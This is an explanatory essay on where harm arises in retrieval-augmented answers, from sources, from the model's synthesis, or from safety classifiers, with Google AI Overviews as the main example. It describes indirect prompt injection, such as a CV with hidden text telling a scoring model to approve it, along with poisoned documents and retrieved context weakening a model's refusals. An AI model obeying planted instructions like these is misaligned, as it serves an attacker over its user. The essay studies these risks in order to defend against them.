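# Where the harm lies in retrieval-augmented answers: in the source documents, in the synthesis, or between them

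## How a retrieval-augmented answer is made and where harm can enter

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. Meta AI introduced the technique in 2020. Google now uses it for AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, and companies use it for assistants that answer staff questions from internal files.

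Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) exists because a language model on its own can state only what it learned in training. This parametric knowledge goes out of date, has gaps, and comes without sources. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) describes RAG as combining this knowledge with evidence that the system looks up when the question arrives. The combination can make answers fresher and easier to check, but every answer then depends on both the documents and the model. When an answer does harm, it may not be obvious whether the harm came from the documents, the model, or the combination of the two. Anyone adding a safety check to such a system has to take a position on where the harm arises.

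### From question to answer

Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The question is useful to follow through the system because it is harmless, yet much can still go wrong in answering it.

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The system needs a corpus, the collection it will search, such as the open web, Wikipedia or a shared drive of manuals. Software cuts each document into passages and usually converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Google's AI Overviews use its ordinary search index as their corpus, so a page has to be in that index before an Overview can show it.

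The system turns the lawn question into one or more searches. Google's model writes extra queries, a practice the company calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, Google's examples are searches for the best weedkillers, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The answer will depend partly on the results of these searches, which the user didn't type.

The system then ranks the passages. A common method is to compute an embedding q for the query and compare it with the embedding p of each passage by cosine similarity, (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖). The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system sorts the passages by this score and keeps the top few. The score measures only whether a passage is about the question, so a page of bad advice on lawn weeds can score as high as a page of good advice. Google relies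 on the ranking systems of ordinary Search, which also weigh quality and work alongside spam filters.

Next, the system pastes the chosen passages into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes, which also contains the developer's instructions and the user's question. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to putting data and instructions in the same channel. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) identifies two "trust boundaries", points where material that an outsider may control enters a part of the system that others rely on. The first is where documents enter the collection, in which they can persist, and the second is where passages enter the model's prompt and can shape the answer directly.

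The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it and what it learned in training. A developer can tell it to use only the passages, but nothing in the mechanism enforces that instruction. For example, if the passages on lawns cover only mowing and weeding, the model may still add a sentence on when to fertilise, which will look the same on screen as the sentences based on the passages.

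Citations ought to show whether an answer came from the retrieved documents or from the model's parametric knowledge. Whether they can depends on how the system makes them, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Some systems write the answer and then search for sources to attach to it, so their citations cannot show how the model arrived at a sentence. Other systems have the model write its citations along with the text, and those may show it, though nothing guarantees that they do. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree, or even one that only praises Berlin's night life. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. When the document does agree, a reader cannot detect it, because the answer and the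 citation are the same as they would have been if the model had used the source.

### Where a check can sit

A safety check can examine each passage, the answer, or the two together. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, supports all three. Its "retrieval rails" can reject a passage before the model reads it, or alter it, for instance by masking personal data. Its "output rails" can block or edit the answer. The toolkit can also screen the user's question, but any chatbot can do this, with or without retrieval.

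A different check compares the answer with the retrieved passages. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a version in which a language model assesses whether the passages support the answer, without drawing on outside knowledge. The check returns a score between 0 and 1, and in the sample set-up the assistant declines to answer when the score falls below 0.5. NVIDIA classes this as an output rail because it runs after the answer is generated, but unlike a filter for abusive language in the answer, it also needs the passages.

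Where a check sits in the process does not determine what it detects. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that tests its passages immediately after retrieval. It computes the average cosine similarity between the question and the passages, and rejects the question if the average is too low. This catches off-topic questions and poor retrieval, but it would not catch a dangerous passage on the right topic. The assistant later compares its finished answer with the passages.

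### What counts as harm

An answer can do harm in very different ways. It can contain dangerous information, such as how to build a weapon. It can state something false about a person or a firm, and courts have begun to rule on such answers. It can give bad advice about medicine, money or lawn care. It can expose private facts. It can also serve the interests of someone other than the user. NIST's examples include answers that recommend fraudulent products or hide certain sources, and systems that send a user's data to an attacker.

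A test may cover only part of this range. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a set of test questions for the safety of RAG systems, covers violent and non-violent crime, sex-related crime, hate, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. It leaves out privacy because its corpus is Wikipedia, which the researchers assume holds no private information. It also leaves out specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, which they consider too poorly defined and too dependent on context. Those are fair reasons for a benchmark, but a system could do well on it and still defame someone or give out a home address. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in RAG, places leaks and attacks at many points along the pipeline, so guarding a single stage is not enough to protect privacy.

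### Six routes to harm

Harm enters most simply when the corpus contains a harmful passage and the model repeats it. Suppose a street newsletter mentions which week the Hendersons will be on holiday, and an assistant that retrieves from the newsletter tells a stranger who asks. The passage is true, and the assistant has reported it accurately. Harmful passages can also be present without anyone having planted them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser took their documents from Wikipedia partly to represent the common case of a collection that people believe is benign but have never checked thoroughly.

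The model may also repeat a false passage. For example, if a gardening blog wrongly claims that table salt kills dandelions and spares the grass, the system may retrieve the blog, the model may repeat the claim, and the reader may salt the lawn. Retrieval can leave the reader worse off in such a case than no retrieval. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on training models to be factual, uses the term "misleading override" for cases where the model starts with the correct answer but a misleading passage causes it to give a wrong one.

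The blogger made an honest mistake, but others might mislead a system deliberately. A poisoned document is one that someone has placed or altered so that a system that retrieves it will give a false or harmful answer. For example, a seller of weedkiller might post a page falsely claiming that a rival's product turns lawns yellow. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that such an attacker need not tamper with the model or the user's question, and that the planted content can persist across questions and sessions. In machine learning, "poisoning" can also mean tampering with the data a model trains on, but a poisoned document in a retrieval corpus leaves the model unchanged.

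Harm can also enter through indirect prompt injection, in which a model may follow an instruction hidden in retrieved content as if its user had given it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. Unlike the false blog on salt, which supplies bad evidence, the CV supplies a command. The categories overlap in practice, since one planted document can do both, and NIST lists knowledge-base poisoning among the techniques of indirect prompt injection.

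Sources differ on how deep this weakness goes. NIST likens it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes text from a source such as a web form as if it were a command. David C considers the comparison dangerous. Developers can eliminate the root cause of SQL injection by making the database keep commands and data separate. A language model only predicts the next token from a run of tokens, so there may never be an equally complete fix.

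Even with sound documents and no attacker, the model may add a claim or distort one. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) gives an example of addition. A student asks what is needed to study in a certain country, the references name documents A and B, and the answer lists A, B and a plausible C. Distortion can be harder to spot. A model may credit one document with a claim from another, or drop the condition that made a piece of advice safe. Google concedes in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, may misinterpret web content or miss context.

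The model may combine harmless passages into something harmful. If one page names a woman's running club and another gives the club's Tuesday route, an answer that combines them accurately can still tell a stranger where she will be. Other combinations are false, and the most common worry is conflation, which means attributing to one person or company what the sources say about another. If a gardener called Tom Reed won a prize and a different Tom Reed paid a fine for dumping waste, an answer that merges them reports that the prize-winner paid the fine. This could also be called distortion, and the border is not sharp, but in conflation each half of the false statement has a true source.

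In the remaining route, the documents themselves may contain nothing harmful. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but having documents in the context may make a model less likely to refuse. For example, a model that declines to write a cruel poem about a neighbour might write it when a few pages on lawn care come before the request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser discuss three possible explanations: text on a related topic may shift the model into a region where its safety training holds less well, the length of the context may be enough by itself, or innocent passages may trigger the recall of unsafe material from parametric knowledge.

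A model may refuse because the request is harmful or because the passages do not contain the answer, and the two kinds of refusal can look the same from outside. A system that refuses only because it lacks information has no real safeguard, and it may stop looking safe once its search improves.

### Truth and support

A claim in an answer is supported when the retrieved passages state or imply it. Both supported and unsupported claims can be true or false.

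| | The passages support the claim | The passages do not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | "Mowing high helps grass crowd out weeds", which a retrieved page states | "Dandelions regrow from the root", which the model learned in training and no retrieved page mentions |
| **The claim is false** | "Salt kills dandelions and spares the grass", which the mistaken blog states | "Clover never returns once you pull it up", which the model invented |

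The salt claim is a problem for anyone who trusts citations. As Wallat and colleagues note, a wrong answer can carry a correct citation. Here the link works and the page contains what the answer attributes to it, but the salt still kills the grass. The dandelion claim is right, but the sources don't contain it, so a strict comparison with the passages will count it as a fault.

Researchers often call support "faithfulness" or "groundedness" and measure it claim by claim. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing systems that answer questions from company documents, uses a language model to break the answer into claims and look for evidence for each one in the passages. The score is (S + 0.5P) / N, where S is the number of supported claims, P the number with partial support and N the total. An answer with two supported claims, one partially supported claim and one unsupported claim scores 2.5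 / 4, or 0.625. The paper describes the score as a measure of grounding, not correctness. Common knowledge counts as supported even if no passage contains it, so the line about dandelion roots might well pass. Wallat and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, calling a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

Whole answers are harder to classify than single claims. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants for company questions, allows for an answer that contains the expected facts along with unsupported additions. It also allows for an answer that is faithful but incorrect because it acknowledges missing evidence when the question did have an answer.

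Product descriptions tend to blur the distinction. NVIDIA describes a "yes" from its comparison check as meaning that the response is factually correct, but the check can't establish this because it uses only the passages. Google is more careful, saying that it designed AI Overviews to show only information supported by high-quality web results, which is a claim about both support and source quality. Its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* still warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

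Whether a claim is true or supported by its source does not determine how much harm it can do. A burglar could use the Hendersons' holiday dates, which were correct and supported by the newsletter. The invented claim about clover is false and unsupported, and it wastes somebody's afternoon.

There are three possible views of what a safety check should judge. The first is that it should judge the retrieved passages, because a model cannot repeat a passage or follow an instruction in it if it never receives the passage. The second is that it should judge the finished answer, because the reader sees and acts on the answer, wherever its content came from. The third is that it should judge how well the answer matches the passages, because only a comparison can show what the model added, changed or wrongly joined.

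## The view that checks should judge the retrieved passages

If every passage a system retrieves is true, and the answer states only what those passages state or imply, then the answer must also be true. This is the basic case for checking the sources. Many operators already have some way of telling good documents from bad, such as a search engine's ranking or a medical library's editors, and it seems wasteful not to use it before the model writes anything.

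One bad document can also spoil many answers. If a blog that recommends salt for dandelions ranks near the top for forty different questions about weeds, removing it fixes all forty answers and prevents the same mistake in answers to future questions. A check on answers would have to catch the mistake in forty different wordings.

A company with 2,000 manuals and 50,000 staff questions a month can pay an engineer to read every manual, but probably not every answer. The company can also delay reviewing a manual for a week until someone who understands it is available, but users expect answers in seconds.

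Google gave a version of this view in June 2026, after a Munich court held it liable for false AI Overviews. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the summaries "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". Organizations that curate their own collections can make a stronger claim. Much of the web is wrong, so summaries that reflect it may be wrong too, but a hospital may want an assistant to do no more than reflect the hospital's approved protocols.

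### How operators control what the model reads

The most direct method is curation, in which someone decides which documents enter the corpus. A hospital might admit only its current protocols, and a law firm only statutes in force and cases that no higher court has overruled. A named person can then vouch for every document. But a protocol that was right in March can be wrong by October, so someone has to check each new version and remove the old one.

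Nobody can curate the open web in this way, so search engines rank it. About 16,000 contractors score Google's search results against a manual, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Google uses the scores in bulk to test and train its ranking systems, and a single score does not change a page's rank. So when an Overview draws on a page about weeds, probably nobody has vouched for that page. Ranking is also relative, so the best available page comes first even when it is poor.

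Google described its current process in November 2026 in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, guidance that Schwartz (2026) quotes in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google's systems first examine the ranked results for relevance, then give the model snippets from those pages to base the Overview on. The model may also run related searches. It writes from the results and links to pages that support what it has written.

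A check on whole documents can miss misleading snippets, because a passage from a sound page can mislead when it is read out of context. For example, a gardening page might list "sprinkle salt on dandelions" under the heading "Mistakes to avoid", and a snippet without the heading would read as advice. An operator could check the snippets themselves, but a checker who sees only the snippet would not see the heading either.

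Operators can also exclude whole kinds of document, such as satire or user posts, for all questions or only some. Topic filters work on individual passages. A classifier or a list of terms marks passages on a topic such as explosives, and the system drops them before the model reads them.

Provenance records store where each document came from, who wrote it, which version it is and when it entered the corpus. They don't improve any document, but they let an operator trace a bad answer to the page behind it, withdraw the page, and look for other answers that relied on it. Readers can see some provenance information too. In 2022 Google expanded "About this result", a panel that gives people background on a search result before they visit the page. In May 2026 it introduced "Highly Cited" labels to make original reporting easier to find, according to PPC Land's *Google brings Preferred Sources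 into AI Overviews and AI Mode today* (2026). The same update extended to AI answers a feature that lets people choose their preferred sites. Those choices reflect taste more than quality, since a reader may prefer an unreliable site.

### Google's errors of May 2024

In May 2024 Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and people soon shared screenshots of absurd answers. One told people to eat at least one small rock a day, and another recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google has changed the product a good deal since then, but its explanation at the time, *AI Overviews*, is still a useful account of how bad answers can come from sources.

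According to Google, practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and few web pages discussed the question seriously. Google calls such a gap a "data void". PC Gamer's *Those erroneous search results were just the AI doing its job* identifies the origin of the answer as a joke from the satirical newspaper The Onion. A geological software company had republished the joke, and the Overview linked to that copy. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. Google conceded that Overviews had misread a page in a small number of cases, and added that many of the circulating screenshots were fakes.

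The rock answer is a good example for those who want to check sources, because it matched its source and would have passed a comparison of the two. But checking the source would not have been easy. The joke was on a geology company's site, and a system that rated whole sites might have counted that in the joke's favour for a question about rocks.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. Some limited the sources an Overview could use, by restricting satire and humour, and by restricting user posts in responses that could offer misleading advice. Others withheld the Overview itself. Google improved its detection of nonsensical questions, restricted Overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful, and added further restrictions for health. Withholding the answer makes sense in a data void, where better ranking cannot help because there is no good page to rank.

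Google also reported finding content-policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with Overviews. That figure covers material potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules. It gives little indication of how often Overviews repeated jokes or bad advice.

### What Google has changed since

By March 2025 Google had set a higher bar for sources on "Your Money or Your Life" questions, where poor information could do serious damage. It had also changed Overviews to keep them from appearing in data voids, and had adapted its spam protection for them. In AI Mode, it aimed to show links instead of a generated answer, where appropriate, when a search suggested that someone was vulnerable, for instance to self-harm. Google warned that if most web content on a topic favors one side, AI Mode's responses may do the same.

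Google also cited its "best-in-class quality ranking systems" to justify extending Overviews to thousands more health topics, according to BGR's *AI Overviews Will Show Even More Health Info In Google Search*. In January 2026, it removed the Overviews for two searches about normal liver test results after The Guardian found misleading health information in the feature, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Google maintained that high-quality websites supported many of the answers the newspaper had criticised. Even if they did, a page that is correct for a doctor can still falsely reassure someone at home, because normal ranges vary with the laboratory and the patient.

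User posts have since become more prominent. PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) describes changes Google announced in May 2026 to bring first-hand views from public discussions into its AI answers. These changes do not quite contradict the limits of 2024, which applied to responses that could offer misleading advice. Forums are useful for learning whether a lawnmower is noisy, but it is difficult to use them for such questions while keeping them out of answers about medicine. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a risk assessment by a non-profit that reviews media for families, found that Google's AI features gave forum and social media posts the same authority as medical institutions and peer-reviewed research.

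Counts of cited websites can make the problem look worse or better than it is. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, a study of German health searches by the search-marketing firm SE Ranking, found that Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site. YouTube accounted for 20,621 of 465,823 citations, or 4.43%, while the medical reference MSD Manuals came third with about 2%. But hospitals also post on YouTube, and a count by site doesn't distinguish a surgeon's lecture from a wellness influencer's video.

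Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control* that Google gathered its ranking guidance in one place in November 2026 and published the principles behind it. Overviews still rely on the ordinary ranking systems, so the case for Overviews still depends heavily on the quality of Google's search results.

### Whether better sources make better answers

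Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested part of this in an independent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 Overviews that appeared. They rated the cited sites with an existing score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites' credibility. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.645 for those on the first page of ordinary results. Social and user-post platforms supplied 14.2% of the links in Overviews and 41.4% of those on the first page. Their share of Overview links was 10.7% in health and 28.9% in beauty and fashion, which is consistent with Google applying a stricter standard to medical questions.

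These numbers are encouraging for anyone who favours source controls, with some caveats. The credibility score covered only about 60% of the cited links, and it rates sites rather than pages. An earlier study found that Overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search, though Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's coarser measure may explain this result. Nearly 30% of the sites cited in Overviews did not appear in the first-page results. The researchers infer that Google selects sources for Overviews by a separate mechanism, though the related searches that Google describes could explain at least part of the gap.

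The quality of the sources was barely correlated with the support for the claims (about 0.045), accounting for about 0.2% of the variation in support. Overall, 11% of claims lacked support in the cited pages, and the researchers conclude that improving the sources alone is unlikely to reduce that figure.

Someone who favours checking sources can accept this result, since there is no obvious reason why a model should copy Reuters more accurately than it copies Facebook. Good sources ought to make the claims that match them more likely to be true. Those claims were 89% of the total, and the audit did not measure whether they were true. This reply is fair, but the inheritance argument needs both true passages and an answer that keeps to them, and checking passages can secure only the first. In the Munich case, the court found that the Overviews had made accusations that none of the linked pages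 contained.

### Whether a document can be harmful in itself

A toxicology reference might list the lethal dose of a drug, the delay before symptoms appear and the antidote. A doctor can use the page to save a patient and a poisoner can use it to plan a murder, so the harm depends on who reads it. A reviewer who approves the page in advance can confirm that it is correct but can only guess how people will use it.

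The joke about rocks shows that harm can also depend on the setting. On The Onion's site, the newspaper's name and the surrounding stories make the joke obvious. The geology company removed some of that context by republishing it, and an Overview removed the rest by presenting it as advice. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) describes a similar loss with ordinary health pages. Patients used to see hospital sites, public health agencies, forums and wellness blogs side by side and could compare them. An Overview removes that comparison, as when one gave confident instructions for cleaning teeth with coconut oil. A dubious blog probably does less harm as one result among ten than as the basis for the only answer a person reads.

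Supporters of this view have a good reply in the case of the joke. Although the harm depends on how a page is used, an operator knows beforehand that a summary will repeat the page's content without its surroundings, so it can judge each page for that use. The operator can leave satire in the search results and keep it out of the summaries.

The toxicology page is harder to judge because its readers use it for different purposes. A hospital that runs a poisons assistant on a curated collection can restrict it to clinical staff, which makes one use of the page far more likely than the others. A public search engine cannot do this, though it can still block documents that have almost no legitimate use, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. Most of a toxicology reference does have legitimate uses.

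Filtering by topic can therefore remove many harmless passages, even when the filter is good. In a corpus of a million passages, 1,000 of them dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly removes 1% of the rest would remove 950 dangerous passages and 9,990 harmless ones. The mistakes would cluster in medicine, chemistry and crime prevention, where lawful works share much of their vocabulary with dangerous ones. If a parent asked about a child who had swallowed weedkiller, the assistant might find nothing on the subject. Worse, the model might answer from its parametric knowledge, with no source to check.

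Defenders of filtering can point out that the reference work still exists, and that a system can link to it without summarising it. They can also filter by question, withholding the toxicology passages only when the wording suggests an intention to harm. This would spare most lawful readers, but it gives up the advantage of checking each document once, before anyone asks. Google's higher bar for health and money also gives this up, since it depends on the question as well as the page.

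Moving the check to the finished answer would not remove the difficulty. A paragraph on the lethal dose of a drug reads the same to a doctor and a poisoner, whether it comes from a textbook or a model. A later check has a more modest advantage, because by then the system has both the question and the exact words the user is about to read.

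## The view that checks should judge the finished answer

A retrieved passage cannot do harm until something from it reaches a reader. An assistant that has read a toxicology page might tell a worried parent only the antidote and when to call an ambulance. A check on the answer would allow this response, because nothing in it is dangerous.

The main attraction of this view is that every route to harm ends in the finished answer. Advice to put salt on a lawn is just as harmful whether it came from a mistaken blogger, a dishonest rival or the model itself. A check that recognises the advice as bad can stop it in all three cases, so the operator doesn't have to guess the route in advance. The exception is an assistant that can also act, for instance by sending email, because a hidden instruction may do harm before there is an answer to check.

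In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) argue for checking the finished answer, using a classifier they developed at Astroware AI. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about pesticide toxicity, and several paragraphs into the reply the model starts giving instructions for making a poison. A check on the question would miss this, and so would a check on the retrieved passages if the model took the instructions from what it learned in training.

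### Who should stand behind the answer

There is also a moral argument for judging the answer. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, written soon after the Munich judgment against Google, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that a company should be as liable for mistakes in AI summaries as it would be if it had paid people to write them.

Schneier and Sanders base their argument on an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company is not responsible for what its customers say, but a newspaper is responsible for what it prints because it chooses the words. Ordinary search mostly helps people find what others have published, while an AI Overview rewrites it, and Schneier and Sanders regard this as the kind of editorial discretion a newspaper exercises. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), Google argued in the German case that its AI merely conveys what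 other people have written.

Schneier and Sanders also worry that if a company were liable for its staff but not for its software, it could save on wages and escape responsibility by replacing people with software. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. Bhardwaj, who teaches strategy at the University of Bath, also wants companies to answer for their AI products, at least for harms they could have foreseen.

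Some products might not survive such a rule, and Schneier and Sanders accept that. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This is probably much too high, because it assumes that every search produces an Overview, while only about 14% of trending searches did in the audit by Xu and colleagues. At that rate, there would still be over 2,000 erroneous summaries a second, but most would be harmless, as Schneier and Sanders say.

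I see no flaw in the comparison with hired writers when it comes to blame, but it doesn't settle where a check should go.

A newspaper is liable for what it prints, so its editors ask reporters for their notes. A company liable for its summaries might likewise check its sources, its answers or both. The argument from liability supports judging the system by its answers, but it doesn't settle which stage to check. When an AI Overview falsely called the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac a sex offender, the damage to him did not depend on which stage had failed.

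### How a safety classifier works

The usual tool for checking answers is a safety classifier, a model that labels a text safe or unsafe under a written list of harms. Meta's original Llama Guard, from 2023, is a language model that reads the list and the conversation, then writes a verdict. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces a 2025 successor's list of 14 categories, including violent crime, defamation, specialised advice, privacy and false information about elections.

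Developers train a classifier by collecting replies, labelling each one and adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not trained on the written policy itself and has to infer it from the examples. Poorly chosen examples can teach it the wrong rule. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier does not learn to treat the word "make" as a danger sign. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million examples.

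OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the developer's policy as input with each text, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. But OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better, and processing a policy each time is slower.

Most classifiers produce a score before they produce a verdict. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that answers a yes/no question, such as whether a reply promotes violence. The model assigns a number to each possible answer, z_yes and z_no, and the score is

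s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 1, the score is about 0.73. Shieldstral would flag this reply because its threshold is 0.5. An operator who raised the threshold to 0.8 would let the reply through.

With a higher threshold, the classifier blocks fewer harmless replies but misses more harmful ones. Recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Qwen3Guard gives the operator some control over this trade-off through a third label, "controversial", which a strict setting treats as unsafe and a loose setting treats as safe.

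Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a check that waits for the finished answer must either delay the display or run after the user has read some of the text. HaloGuard 2.0 scores each token as it appears and can stop the reply partway, but the user may already have seen the first harmful words. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it when showing even those words would be unacceptable.

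### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 answers a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag 80 harmful answers and 1,998 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the flagged answers would be harmful, and the classifier would miss the other 20 harmful answers.

In general, if a share p of answers is harmful, the recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, the share of alarms that are correct is

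pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on the harmless answers. For half the alarms in the example to be correct, the classifier would have to flag only about 1 in 1,250 harmless answers.

Harm can be rare in practice, but how rare depends on its type. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate on each type of test by how often that type of request occurs in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For an older DeepSeek model, the result was about 0.01% for self-harm and 3.4% for sexual content, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit both.

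Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found the same problem in a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. On English messages, its false-positive rate was between 0% and 4.3%, depending on the type of harm. For a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, Tuzhykov calculated cautious lower bounds of 8% to 20% on the share of alarms that would be correct. The bounds are low partly because the tests were small. A classifier that makes no mistakes on fewer than 120 harmless messages may still have a false-positive rate of 3%. The study tested synthetic messages rather than AI answers, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

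An operator can raise the threshold until false positives are rare, but recall may fall sharply. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this at Apple with a language model they had trained as a safety classifier, which reasoned before each verdict. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, its recall averaged 76.9% and its false-positive rate 15.3%. When they held false positives to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. These averages include tests on users' questions. On the five sets of model replies, recall at the stricter setting ranged from 0% to 8.4%.

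Without the reasoning step, average recall at the 1% limit was 40.0%. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, which made it hard to separate safe texts from unsafe ones by adjusting the threshold. In one case, a safe text's unsafe score rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

False alarms do less damage if they lead to a second look instead of a blocked answer. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in sensitive areas such as biology, and a slower reasoning model to review it. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power. The second model's alarms are more likely to be correct because harm is less rare in the material it receives, but it cannot catch anything the first classifier missed.

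### How well current classifiers do

Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard 2.0 on 12,347 replies from six public English test sets. It flagged 80.5% of the harmful replies and 14.3% of the harmless ones. They also calculated its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful replies flagged) and precision (the share of flags that are correct), on a scale where 100 is perfect. They compared this with F1 scores that other developers had published for other classifiers.

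| Classifier | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest | Average of all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 87.2 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 87.0 | 62.0 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 88.2 | 63.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

The averages combine very different results. HaloGuard 2.0 leads easily on HarmBench and SafeRLHF but misses 30.1% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest. The comparison also favours it somewhat, because its developers used errors on the same six test sets to design more training examples, although they screened out copies of the test replies. They also tuned its thresholds on the test sets, but this seems to have mattered little, since the average was 83.3 when they tuned on one half and tested on the other.

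About half of the test replies are harmful, so these scores would greatly overstate how often alarms are correct in ordinary use, where harmful replies are rarer. But many of the harmless test replies are deliberately difficult, and a classifier should make fewer mistakes on everyday questions. Some apparent mistakes are faults in the tests. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of the classifier and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels.

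They also found that an early version hardly judged the answers. They tested it on 332 pairs of replies, each with a harmful and a harmless reply to the same question. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It had apparently learned to judge the question instead. Further training on matched pairs helped reduce false positives on the six test sets by 38%.

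None of these test sets measures how well a classifier would catch ordinary factual errors in answers written from documents. They mostly cover replies that are abusive or help with something dangerous, where much of the harm is visible in the words themselves.

### What an answer does not reveal

Suppose an answer says that a small turf supplier paid a fine in 2023 for selling contaminated soil. Buyers ought to know this if it is true, but the claim could ruin the firm if it is false. A classifier that receives only the question and the answer must give the same score in both cases, because the text is identical. It may have learned enough in training to recognise a false claim about a famous company, but it probably learned nothing about the turf supplier.

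The list of harms may not cover the claim. Llama Guard 4 defines defamation as a statement that is verifiably false and likely to injure "a living person's reputation", which leaves out companies. A list in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) includes corporate defamation, but a longer list doesn't give the classifier evidence of whether the supplier paid a fine. Llama Guard 4's model card says that judging defamation may require current facts, and recommends more complex systems where such harms are a major concern.

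Misinformation in general fits these lists poorly. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested several classifiers on requests to write misinformation and found that many of the requests matched no category of harm, even when they were clearly misleading. A finished answer may be even harder to classify, since it need not show that anyone meant to mislead.

A correct figure can also mislead when the answer omits a condition. A leaflet might give the maximum dose of a drug as 40 mg a day, or 20 mg for people with kidney disease. An answer that gives only the 40 mg figure is accurate and fluent, but dangerous for readers with kidney disease. A classifier cannot detect the omission without the leaflet. It could flag every answer that mentions a dose, under a category such as specialised advice, but it would then flag complete answers too.

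Citations pose a similar problem. An answer may link its claim about the fine to a local newspaper report that mentions the supplier only as the sponsor of a flower show. The link makes the claim look well sourced, and a classifier given only the answer cannot check the claim against the report.

### Checking the answer against outside knowledge

Supporters of this view can reply that a checker needn't rely on the answer's wording. It could look up the fine in a regulator's records, or the dose in a medical reference. This could catch errors that comparing the answer with the retrieved passages would miss. For example, an independent reference on lawn care could show that the advice about salt is bad even though the blog supports it.

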